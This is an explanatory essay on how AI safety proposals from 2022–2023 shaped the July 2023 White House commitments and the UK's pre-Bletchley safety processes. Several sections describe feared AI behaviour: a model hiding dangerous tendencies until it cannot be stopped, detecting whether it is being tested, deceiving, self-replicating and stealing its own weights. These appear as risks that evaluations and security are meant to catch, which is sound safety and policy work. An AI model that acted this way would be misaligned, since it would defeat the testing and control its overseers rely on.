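# How moderate AI safety writing shaped the July 2023 White House commitments and the UK's Bletchley safety processes

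## The two documents, the moderate view, and how influence can be shown

In 2023 the US and UK governments each published a text on how companies should handle their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The American text lists eight voluntary commitments that seven US companies made at the White House in July. The British text, published in October, days before the government hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, describes nine "emerging processes" for AI safety. Both contain measures that AI safety researchers and their funders had already proposed, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting trained models against theft. It is harder to establish how much those proposals influenced the texts, because companies, officials and campaigners had ideas of their own.

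The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* groups its eight commitments under safety, security and trust. They include adversarial testing, labels for AI-generated images, and research on climate change and cancer detection. The items about particular models cover only generative models (systems that produce text, images and the like) that are more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, for which the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples. These items therefore applied to no product that the public could use in July 2023. No new law backed the commitments. The companies intended to keep them in force until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect, and the administration called them only a first step towards binding obligations.

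The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The government had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and it wrote this text as a companion for their readers. It described the processes as a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations, said they were not government policy, and declined to recommend any particular combination. Six of the nine processes matched promises that many of the companies had made in July. The other three were a framework for putting conditions on the development of stronger models, monitoring for misuse, and controls on training data. Seven companies had said they would carry out the measures in the American list. Nobody signed the British text, so a measure's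 inclusion there showed only that officials thought it worth listing and placed no obligation on the companies.

### Alignment, weights and tests

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. With a weak system, developers can mostly do this by retraining it when someone notices a mistake. Researchers disagree about systems whose work people can no longer easily check. Some expect current methods to work on these systems with effort, and others expect them to fail without new scientific advances.

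The UK government distinguished this problem, which it called a "controllability" issue, from dangerous capabilities. By a controllability issue it meant a model's tendency to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. By dangerous capabilities it meant abilities that could cause substantial harm through misuse or accident. A model can have dangerous capabilities without a controllability issue. For example, a model that obeys every instruction is still dangerous if it can help a would-be terrorist make a pathogen.

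Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on other computers, out of reach of the developer's filters and usage rules, and may be able to remove the safeguards added in training. The UK government pointed out that a developer cannot recall weights it has released openly, and the same is true of stolen weights.

Two common ways to find out what a model can do are model evaluations and red teaming. Model evaluations, such as benchmarks, give numerical results that other people can easily reproduce. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to misuse or break the system. Safety researchers care most about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as helping with a weapon or copying itself to other computers and continuing to run there (self-replication).

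### Who was worried, and what they wanted

By the middle of 2023, the chief executives of three leading AI companies had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who shared this concern disagreed about how to address it.

Some wanted development to stop, a position Miotti and Wasil (2023) set out in *Taking control*, written for the campaign group Control AI shortly before the Bletchley summit. They saw scaling, the building of ever larger and more autonomous systems, as the danger because alignment was far from solved and no company had safeguards that would control the systems scaling would eventually produce. They asked governments to prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which they put at about the size of ChatGPT, with an exemption for one international laboratory. Below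 the cap, developers of potentially dangerous systems would have to give evidence of safety before they went ahead.

Others thought the attention should go to present harms. A 2023 TIME profile of the British policy researcher Jess Whittlestone gave racial bias in AI systems as an example. Whittlestone had worked mostly on extreme risks, yet she told the magazine she was almost worried that attention to them had gone too far, at the expense of inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. She had also co-written a paper arguing that dividing near-term from long-term risks is unhelpful. *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, from her think tank, CLTR, records claims that CLTR staff heard at events alongside the summit that technology companies had driven the government's focus on frontier models in order to control the conversation about regulation. *UK AI Summit Debrief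 Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also noted that putting long-term risks first was controversial. Several items in the White House commitments did cover present harms, including bias, discrimination and privacy.

People between these positions thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but that developers could manage the danger if they tested their systems as they improved and held back when the results were bad. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, states this moderate view clearly. METR expected that adequate protection against an AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so hasten the arrival of such an AI, would require major advances in basic science over an unpredictable period. It allowed that a company might have to commit to an indefinite pause.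 METR differed from Miotti and Wasil in believing that tests would reveal dangerous abilities early enough for a pause to work.

### From the moderate view to tests, security and conditions

METR's reasoning starts from uncertainty about when AI models will develop dangerous abilities. A rule that ties further development to test results would halt development if the dangers prove real and let it continue if they prove overblown. METR designed the rule so that both people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry could accept it. A ban would not appeal to the second group, and it would forgo the benefits of further development if the fears were wrong.

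The rest follows from an example. Suppose tests find that a language model could guide a would-be terrorist step by step through laboratory protocols for a biological weapon. The developer must prevent anyone inside or outside the company from getting that help, whether by monitoring users, restricting use or training the model to refuse very reliably. It also needs security strong enough that nobody can steal the weights, since a thief could ignore these safeguards. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it protects them as well as it can and builds no more models with such abilities until its security improves. If it does both, it may continue, and society keeps the medical research that the same knowledge is likely to support.

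Security has a second purpose when models can self-replicate. METR feared that malicious actors could release a self-copying system as a new kind of computer worm, which might be impractical to shut down if it had even a few human helpers. The weights therefore had to be safe from outsiders, and potentially from the model itself, until society could cope with such a system.

METR also had a practical motive, since a company can adopt a policy of this kind without waiting for a legislature. It hoped that the experience would inform later standards, audits and laws, and expected voluntary promises to be insufficient on their own. In late October 2023 it edited its page to make this clearer, after readers worried that it seemed to offer conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that governments could achieve globally and reliably. It added that its own staff held varying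 views, so the disagreement between moderates and people who wanted a halt existed partly within METR.

Miotti and Wasil raised five objections to the scheme, of unequal strength. One was that such policies need not specify whether a company will pause once it finds a dangerous model. That is unfair to METR, which lists readiness to pause as an essential component, though a company could always write a weaker policy. Their objection about enforcement is stronger. METR would let a developer continue scaling if it judged its competitors' risks unacceptable and had exhausted the other remedies, provided it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Under a voluntary scheme, no outsider can overrule that judgement. Miotti and Wasil also argued that the burden of proof was the wrong way round, because development continues until somebody shows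 it is dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must first show that it is safe.

The strongest objection concerns the tests, and the moderates conceded much of it. METR said that development would halt in the right cases "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", but admitted that the science was too new to guarantee this accuracy. The UK government thought it unlikely that anyone could define a set of observations that would detect every identified risk reliably enough. CLTR wrote after the summit that red teaming and evaluations work best when the tester knows precisely what to look for. If the tests miss a danger, a conditional policy allows development that a ban would have stopped. The disagreement over alignment is therefore largely about how well dangers can be measured.

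### The organisations

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, an American funder that works mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said in the announcement that it had supported AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

ARC Evals began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. It had public partnerships to test the systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that made the July commitments. It became a separate non-profit and announced the name METR on 4 December 2023.

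The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford University in 2021 and became independent. It does research, trains people for jobs in AI policy and helps place them. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, GovAI wrote memos for British policymakers that year and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The report also names Open Philanthropy as its largest funder to date. A member of GovAI's founding team left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to the president of Anthropic.

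The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank founded in 2020. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) described its mission as transforming global resilience to extreme risks, in a briefing paper that CLTR produced with a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Whittlestone was CLTR's head of AI policy and also an affiliate of GovAI. Her GovAI profile, *Jess Whittlestone*, features two papers from the moderate side of the debate, one on testing models for extreme risks and one on regulating frontier AI. Agreement between GovAI and CLTR is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

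The main body inside government was a taskforce led by the investor Ian Hogarth, called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth later wrote, in a progress report for what is now the AI Security Institute, that the department had just one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the November summit, and was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). The science secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

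### Four grades of evidence

The best evidence that a researcher influenced an official text is a record that they helped to draft it or worked on secondment in the office that did. CLTR wrote that it had contributed to and reviewed parts of the British text, especially those on model reporting, information sharing and risk governance. This claim is specific, and CLTR made it in public, where officials could have contradicted it, though CLTR relies on donations and so has reason to advertise its influence. The secondments are weaker evidence. GovAI's account of its own doesn't name a particular document. CLTR announced Whittlestone's one-day-a-week secondment to the department only after the British text was out, and her task was to advise on regulation, so her secondment isn't evidence of influence on the text.

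Citations and acknowledgements can also show influence. METR credited Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the content of the responsible scaling idea, and thanked Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. This establishes who shaped METR's version, which is only one step in the longer path of influence. Citations can also be very weak evidence. GovAI reported that witnesses before the US House and Senate had cited a paper some of its researchers helped to write, but those citations don't show what the lawmakers did with the paper.

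A distinctive idea with no other known source is weaker evidence still. The White House list of risks for red teams to consider includes models' ability to "self-replicate", an unusual item beside weapons, hacking and bias. METR had posted an update on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023, four months earlier, and in September it equated the White House's term with the ability it was studying. It is reasonable to infer that METR's work influenced the list, but the inference would be much weaker if someone found the same idea in another adviser's notes. Even if the inference is correct, the idea may have reached the White House through OpenAI or Anthropic without any official reading METR's work.

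Timing alone is the weakest grade of evidence for influence. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in its annual report that policymakers had awakened to AI "quite abruptly". In such a year, almost any proposal would have come out shortly before some government text that resembled it.

Similar wording can mislead readers about influence, as bug bounties show. In these schemes, companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws in their software. The White House commitments include bounties for unsafe behaviour in AI systems, and the UK government compared its process for reporting vulnerabilities to "bug bounty programs". A researcher who had recommended AI bounties that spring would have found the phrase in both texts. But the software industry already ran such schemes, and the White House wording lets companies add AI to their "existing" ones, so the researcher and the officials could have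 drawn on that practice independently. The match with the UK text adds little further evidence, since reporting of vulnerabilities was among the six processes it shared with the July commitments.

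## What researchers and funders proposed before July 2023

The main proposals that could have influenced the companies' promises at the White House on 21 July 2023 appeared between December 2022 and early July 2023. The writers worked for a funder, a testing group, research institutes and the AI companies themselves, and several contributed to more than one text. They broadly agreed on testing and security but disagreed about how much governments should do, above all about licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to train or release a frontier model.

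### Careful and careless developers

The first text was *Racing through a minefield*, by Karnofsky (2022) of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky imagined a company with good reason to think it is close to building extraordinarily powerful AI. Its system could cause a global disaster if it hurries, but a less careful developer could build a dangerous system first if it waits. Karnofsky therefore wanted careful developers to stay in the field. He hoped that together they would remain powerful enough, partly through their own AI systems, to stop careless developers from deploying dangerous systems or to limit the damage.

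Karnofsky doubted that ordinary business incentives would make companies careful enough. A company can train away the bad behaviour it notices, and that may be enough to sell the product. But the same training might teach the system to hide dangerous tendencies until nobody could stop it. He called this the King Lear problem, because Lear learned how his daughters would treat him only once he had given them power over him. Security posed a similar problem. Companies normally protect themselves against ordinary hackers, but a government might also try to steal a model's weights, and it could be much less careful with the system than the company that trained it.

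Karnofsky also described how voluntary promises could become law. Researchers would first develop reasonable tests of whether a system might be dangerous, and the leading companies would promise not to build or deploy a system that failed them. Newer companies would feel pressure to make the same promise, because refusing would put off recruits and investors. Later, governments would write similar principles into regulations and treaties and look for projects that broke them, much as the United States watches other countries for signs of nuclear weapons programmes.

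He also worried that two companies might hurry even if both would prefer to go slowly, because each fears the other will be less careful. He suggested they make a deal, which could range from sharing safety information to merging, though they would have to take care not to break antitrust (competition) law.

In February 2023, Karnofsky published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), which asked companies to put good researchers on alignment, work with safety researchers elsewhere, secure their models better than business alone would require, and help develop safety standards. On his blog, Cold Takes, he offered a sentence with two blanks, one for an ability that would make a system dangerous and one for the measures the company will take if it observes that ability. This is a capability threshold in its simplest form. Karnofsky thought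 it would help a great deal for a company to agree in advance that certain evidence of safety was not good enough, even if it kept plenty of room for judgement. He did not fill in the blanks, and ARC Evals published a worked-out version, the responsible scaling policy, only in September 2023, after the White House event.

He wanted companies to discuss early when they would stop training stronger models, when they would approach the government, and when extremely costly security would be worth the money. They could turn the answers into commitments, but he thought these should generally be non-binding, because nobody could predict the future in enough detail to write binding ones. To make it easier to do the right thing, he advised companies to choose staff and investors who would accept lower profits, and to adopt a legal form that let directors put the public first. Without such a legal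 form, shareholders might sue a company for holding back a profitable system, even one that risked a global catastrophe.

Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. He also said he could name more than one AI company that had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions. His advice therefore partly described what some companies already did, so a later company promise that resembles it may not have come from him.

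Four days later, in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) was much more wary of the state, writing that most of the ways governments could get involved made him nervous. He argued on Cold Takes that governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, so he preferred that they not commit to particular regulations yet. He also feared that they would treat AI mainly as a contest with other countries. He suggested that they recruit officials who understood the risks, gather intelligence on AI abroad, and fund alignment research through the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, which together spent over $10 billion a year. He was more open to government involvement in security, where he thought governments often had more skill than companies and could help protect AI systems or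 even enforce strong protection.

### A first test and a case for licences

By March 2023 the moderates could cite an actual test of an AI model. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center to test GPT-4 before its release for risky behaviour, including persuasion and long-range planning. *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), by the centre's evaluations team, gives more information about its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

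The team's main interest was self-replication. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, later studied it as part of a wider ability, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also includes acquiring resources and adapting to new problems outside the laboratory. They tested language-model agents, models connected to software that lets them act on a computer. The evaluators thought it highly unlikely that casual users could bring the tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude close to this ability without fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. But they found that the surrounding software and the wording of the instructions made a significant difference, and that fine-tuning for unrelated purposes could increase the ability.

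These findings show why testers' access matters. If outside testers cannot fine-tune a model, their failure to make it replicate is weak evidence of what the developer, or a thief with the weights, could make it do. The full paper came out after the July commitments, so it could not have influenced them.

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published on 17 April, Muehlhauser (2023) asked for much more government action than his Open Philanthropy colleague Karnofsky had wanted in February. Muehlhauser thought the United States generally regulated too much, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who responded to one survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

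Muehlhauser's scheme relied on control of computer chips, because developers need large numbers of the most advanced chips in one place to train frontier models at a reasonable cost. He wanted the government to track these chips and to require licences both for bringing large numbers of them together and for frontier models. Muehlhauser thought that security rules would be hard to apply without model licences, because the government would not know enough about who was building what. Without control over chips, developers could use undeclared computing power to escape the other controls.

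Developers of frontier models would then have to protect them against theft, including during training, and put them through stringent safety tests, some of them run by an independent auditor. As an example, Muehlhauser cited part of GPT-4's system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. He also wanted developers to report certain incidents, as airlines do. A regulator could keep many of the reports confidential and still learn from near misses.

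Muehlhauser wanted public money for alignment research too, but warned that badly specified funding could widen the gap between what AI can do and the methods for controlling it. He proposed a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could work together on safety and security. Among other ideas, he also suggested export controls on the largest models, clearer liability for harm caused by AI, and emergency off switches for large computing clusters.

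He wrote the post because many people were asking him for policy ideas. He said the opinions were his own and not Open Philanthropy's, and disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board without pay or shares. He also said that any of the policies could do more harm than good, and that to his knowledge nobody had worked them out in enough detail for immediate use. None of the ideas were original to him, so his list is better evidence of what was circulating in April 2023 than of where any one idea came from.

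### What 51 specialists agreed on

Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, Schuett and six colleagues at GovAI surveyed people at AI companies, universities and civil society groups to find out how widely specialists shared such ideas. They invited 92 people and 51 replied (55.4%). Twenty-five respondents worked at what the survey called "AGI labs", a label that covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

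Respondents rated 50 statements about what these companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement. The table shows what share of all respondents agreed with seven of the statements, and compares the mean scores of company staff with those of 22 respondents from universities and civil society.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Mean score, company staff | Mean score, others |
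|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| Commission outside audits before deployment | 98.0% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Report accidents and near misses | 96.1% | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Pause development on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Raise security with capability, eventually to the level of intelligence agencies | 88.2% | 1.28 | 1.59 |
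| Register large training runs with a state body | 78.4% | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 72.5% | 0.55 | 1.23 |

Company staff supported testing, audits and incident reports as much as other respondents did, but were less keen on pausing and on notifying the government. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant. Across all 50 statements, company staff agreed more than academics or civil society respondents did. Still, the companies would later choose which promises to make, and the survey suggests they would accept outside testing more readily than notifying the government.

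The high level of agreement is less impressive than it looks. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised it, since the statements did not say how or when companies should act. They also thought they had favoured experts they already knew when choosing whom to survey. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, and the list also included Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Whittlestone, so their support is not independent confirmation of what Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had already proposed. Licensing was not among the 50 statements, so the survey did not measure how many of these specialists wanted it.

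Twenty-one of the invited experts attended a workshop on 5 May about the obstacles. Participants said that companies might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did the same, and that cooperation between them could raise antitrust problems. They also said that a company's own findings about risk could be used against it in a lawsuit. Questions that still needed work included how to define thresholds, for example by the amount of computing power used in training, and how to adjust them over time.

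### From test results to decisions

Schuett and colleagues noted that it was unclear exactly what a company should do after finding a dangerous capability. Later that month, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) offered a partial answer. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others included Whittlestone, Garfinkel and the Alignment Research Center's Paul Christiano. Company employees therefore helped write the most detailed proposal on testing, and a company that later promised such tests could have learned of the idea from its own staff.

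"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics. It recommended that developers test whether a model was able to cause such harm and whether it was inclined to. It also recommended that they treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

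Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries. Some would help people do harm, such as by finding and exploiting software flaws, acquiring weapons, manipulating people and planning political strategy. Others would mainly help a system escape control, such as "situational awareness", which includes telling whether it is being tested or used for real. Deception, long-range planning and building new AI systems are also on the list. The last entry, self-proliferation, covers breaking out of a local environment, earning money independently, using it to buy computing power, and finding ways to steal its own weights. This is close to what the Alignment Research Center was testing for, and the resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since Christiano was an author of both this paper and Kinniment and colleagues' paper.

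Before a large training run, the developer would test weaker models for early warning signs and try to predict what the larger model would do. During the run it would repeat the tests at regular intervals. If the results were worrying enough, it would delay or pause training to study the cause, and could then change the training method or train a smaller model instead. Shevlane and colleagues warned developers against changes that merely improved the test scores. They also advised them not to promise customers or investors a model by a certain date, because that would make a pause harder.

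Before deployment, the developer would use its test results to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. Outside researchers and independent auditors would also test the model, and industry standards or regulation could guarantee them a minimum amount of time to do so. The developer would release the model gradually and keep monitoring and testing it, since users might discover abilities that earlier tests had missed.

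Shevlane and colleagues did not say which test result should lead to which response. Under their scheme, "sufficiently concerning" results would justify a pause, but the developer would decide which results qualified. The scheme therefore lacked the fixed thresholds in Karnofsky's sentence.

In early July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed three building blocks that governments would need: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. It called self-regulation an important first step but said that government intervention would also be necessary. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as GovAI and CLTR. The paper came out only about two weeks before the White House event, so it had little time to influence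 the commitments, though its authors could have passed on the ideas earlier.

### The twelve proposals

Twelve proposals from these texts relate most directly to the American and British lists. They overlap with Muehlhauser's twelve ideas but omit some, such as liability and export controls on models.

1. Dangerous-capability evaluations: developers run these tests during training and both before and after release. Shevlane and colleagues described them most fully.
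2. Outside evaluators with real access: independent testers examine a model before release, with enough access to make their results meaningful. Muehlhauser and Shevlane and colleagues both asked for independent audits.
3. Tests for self-replication and loss of control: testers check whether a model could copy itself, escape its developer's control or resist being shut down. ARC Evals worked on replication, and Shevlane and colleagues covered all of these.
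4. Capability thresholds with safeguards fixed in advance: a developer names a dangerous ability beforehand and says what it will do on finding it. The source is the sentence with two blanks that Karnofsky offered in February 2023.
5. A pause if safeguards are missing: a developer stops training or withholds a model that it cannot make safe. Shevlane and colleagues proposed pausing in response to bad test results, and 92.2% of those surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed with a similar statement.
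6. Security for model weights: developers protect weights against theft better than ordinary business would require. Karnofsky asked companies to do this voluntarily, and Muehlhauser wanted it to be compulsory.
7. Notice to government before and during training: developers tell the authorities about large training runs. Schuett and colleagues asked about registering runs in advance, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted continuing reports to regulators.
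8. Incident reporting: developers report accidents and near misses. Muehlhauser's model was aviation.
9. Licensing: developers need government permission to train or release a frontier model. Muehlhauser made the clearest case for it.
10. Tracking of chips and large computing clusters: the government knows who holds the hardware that frontier training requires. This also comes from Muehlhauser.
11. Alignment research: companies and governments put more money and people into it. Karnofsky asked this of both, and Muehlhauser of the government.
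12. Agreements among developers to ease the race: companies cooperate so that none feels forced to cut corners. Karnofsky suggested such deals, and Muehlhauser's antitrust exemption would make them legally safer.

### Licensing and other disagreements

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about licensing even though they worked for the same funder and, by Muehlhauser's account, held similar views of the danger. Both wanted governments to be able to act when AI became more dangerous. Muehlhauser wrote that it was more important to create the ability to slow AI later, during the most dangerous period, than to slow it immediately, and he favoured licences partly because they would help create that ability. Karnofsky feared that rules adopted early would be hard to remove once they no longer made sense, and would leave governments with fewer options. The main question is whether a licensing system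 set up in 2023 could adapt as people learned more. Neither post offers much evidence on this, and Muehlhauser said his was not meant to convince anyone. GPT-4 came out between the two posts, so some of the difference may be due to timing.

The papers with authors from AI companies took a position between the two. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that "in mature governance regimes" a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. They presented approval as a possibility for later and did not say it had to come from the government. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one of several ways to make developers comply, alongside enforcement powers for a supervisory authority. People at the leading companies were willing to discuss licensing in print before the White House event, but neither paper committed any company to it.

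Licensing and chip tracking also differ from the other ten proposals because no company can adopt them alone. A company can voluntarily promise to test its models or protect their weights, but only a government can refuse permission to everyone who has not done so.

Proposals also differed somewhat on how firmly companies should commit to pausing. Karnofsky wanted companies to decide in advance when they would stop, but preferred non-binding commitments. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to get used to the prospect of delays but set no rule for when to stop. Both approaches would leave companies a good deal of discretion, which they had a commercial reason to use.

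Support for cooperation between developers was uneven. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, 92.1% of the 38 people who answered agreed that companies should share information about security threats and incidents. Only 59.0% of 39 agreed that companies should let researchers from rival companies examine their models before deployment. Agreement was lowest, at 42.1% of 38, on whether companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models, and no other statement among the survey's 50 scored lower. Karnofsky went further than these proposals, suggesting that companies make deals to slow down together, or even merge.

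## How the White House commitments were negotiated, May to September 2023

The White House negotiated the July commitments with the leading AI companies over eleven weeks, starting with a meeting of chief executives on 4 May 2023. Officials and reporters have outlined the talks and identified the people in charge, but nobody appears to have named the staff on either side who drafted the text or bargained over its wording. The case that safety researchers influenced the text therefore depends on how their ideas could have reached the negotiators, either through the companies' own employees or through people whom Open Philanthropy funded.

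### The talks

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, ran the administration's work on AI, and his worries did not come from alignment research. Politico's profile of him, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, describes a meeting that spring with Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed helped set up in 2018. They told him that tools like ChatGPT would soon instantly exploit holes in computer code and mimic a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the White House worried about home-made bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". His concern about scams is a likely source of the promise to label AI-generated content, which matches none of the twelve proposals.

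On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in. According to the readout that the White House (2023) published that day, they discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate the systems' safety and security, and how to protect them from malicious actors. The July commitments covered all three subjects, so the agenda was largely set before Shevlane and colleagues published their paper on testing later in May and Anderljung and colleagues published theirs on regulation in July. Karnofsky's and Muehlhauser's posts were already out, but officials also had the government's own guidance to draw on. They asked the companies to follow its AI Risk Management Framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper of October 2022.

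According to Politico's profile of Reed, the administration told the four companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern the industry. Reed's office then "cobbled together" a document with them, setting out what they might agree to. Ben Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023, gave a slightly different account on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). He recalled that the May meeting was about the need for voluntary commitments, which officials then worked on with the companies. In Politico's account the companies could have suggested almost anything, including binding rules, while in Buchanan's the White House had already settled on voluntary commitments. In both accounts, the companies helped write the commitments they later made.

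The companies also had their own reasons to discuss security. The White House disclosed in September that it had held a further meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices at the companies' request. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Google had privately told lawmakers in May that its work was becoming vulnerable to China. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had both called for better protection of model weights, but a company that feared Chinese theft already had reason to protect them.

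By 20 June, top officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI and wanted commitments from companies, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). That day Biden was due to meet critics of the industry in San Francisco, including Tristan Harris, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. In July Vice President Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. The White House also consulted 20 governments, including Britain's, while developing the commitments, so British officials probably knew something of the American plans well before they published their own list.

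Barack Obama may have helped as well. According to The Blaze, aides to him and to Biden told NBC News that he had prepared companies to accept testing before release. The aides had an obvious reason to credit him.

### The July announcement and the second round

On 21 July Biden announced the commitments beside executives of seven companies. According to *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023), they were Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Nick Clegg of Meta, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Kent Walker of Google and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had not attended the May meeting.

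Officials did not claim that the promises were enough. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told Axios (2023) that the government would need legislation to hire experts, hold companies accountable and make the measures last. In August, Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, said in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming 'fast'* (2023) that market realities limited how far individual companies could go, however good their intentions.

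The New York Times was harsher in a report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. The report called the rules largely "the lowest common denominator" and cited experts who thought the companies' practices already reflected them. It also said the companies wanted to forestall or shape regulation and to look responsible. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted that the promises of outside oversight did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. According to Politico's profile of Reed, the administration told critics who found the promises toothless that this was what it could achieve in a month, though the announcement came eleven weeks after the May meeting.

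Even if the companies were already doing most of what they promised, safety researchers may have influenced the commitments indirectly by first changing what some companies did, as with the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 and Claude. This explanation fits testing by outsiders better than ordinary security, which the companies would have wanted anyway.

On 26 July the four companies from the May meeting announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. It gave competitors who had negotiated a common text with the government a permanent place to work together, a modest version of the cooperation Karnofsky had suggested.

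The second round came on 12 September, when Zients and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, hosted Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House listed the same eight promises as in July, again grouped under safety, security and trust, so these companies seem to have accepted the existing text without renegotiating it. The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order.

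### Who bargained, and what they could agree on

Reed's office is the closest thing to a named author of the commitments. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* also credits him with leading the effort that produced them. Common Sense Media had just hired him and had reason to praise him, but its account agrees with Politico's, which drew on two interviews with Reed. Buchanan probably took part, given his phrase "we then worked with them," but he didn't describe his own role.

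Less is known about the companies' side. The New York Times quoted Clegg, Smith and Anna Makanju, a vice-president of OpenAI, but only as endorsing the result. The executives at the ceremony may have approved every line or left the work to policy staff and lawyers.

The companies disagreed about licensing. O'Brien and Miller reported that Smith, in a blog post on the day of the announcement, said Microsoft would go beyond the White House pledge and support a licensing regime for highly capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to adopt licensing. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted in June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A text acceptable to all seven companies was therefore unlikely to endorse licensing, and a voluntary promise could not have created a licensing regime. Its absence from the commitments is weak evidence of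 whether officials had heard the argument for it or found it convincing.

### Company staff who had written the proposals

All four companies that the White House asked for ideas had staff who co-wrote Shevlane et al. or Anderljung et al. A company that needed a list of reasonable measures within a month could have turned to these employees for one that was already largely written.

Anthropic had the closest personal ties to the funder. Politico reported in October that Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Dario Amodei attended both the May meeting and the July announcement. Muehlhauser held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. The company's leaders very probably knew the two men's ideas.

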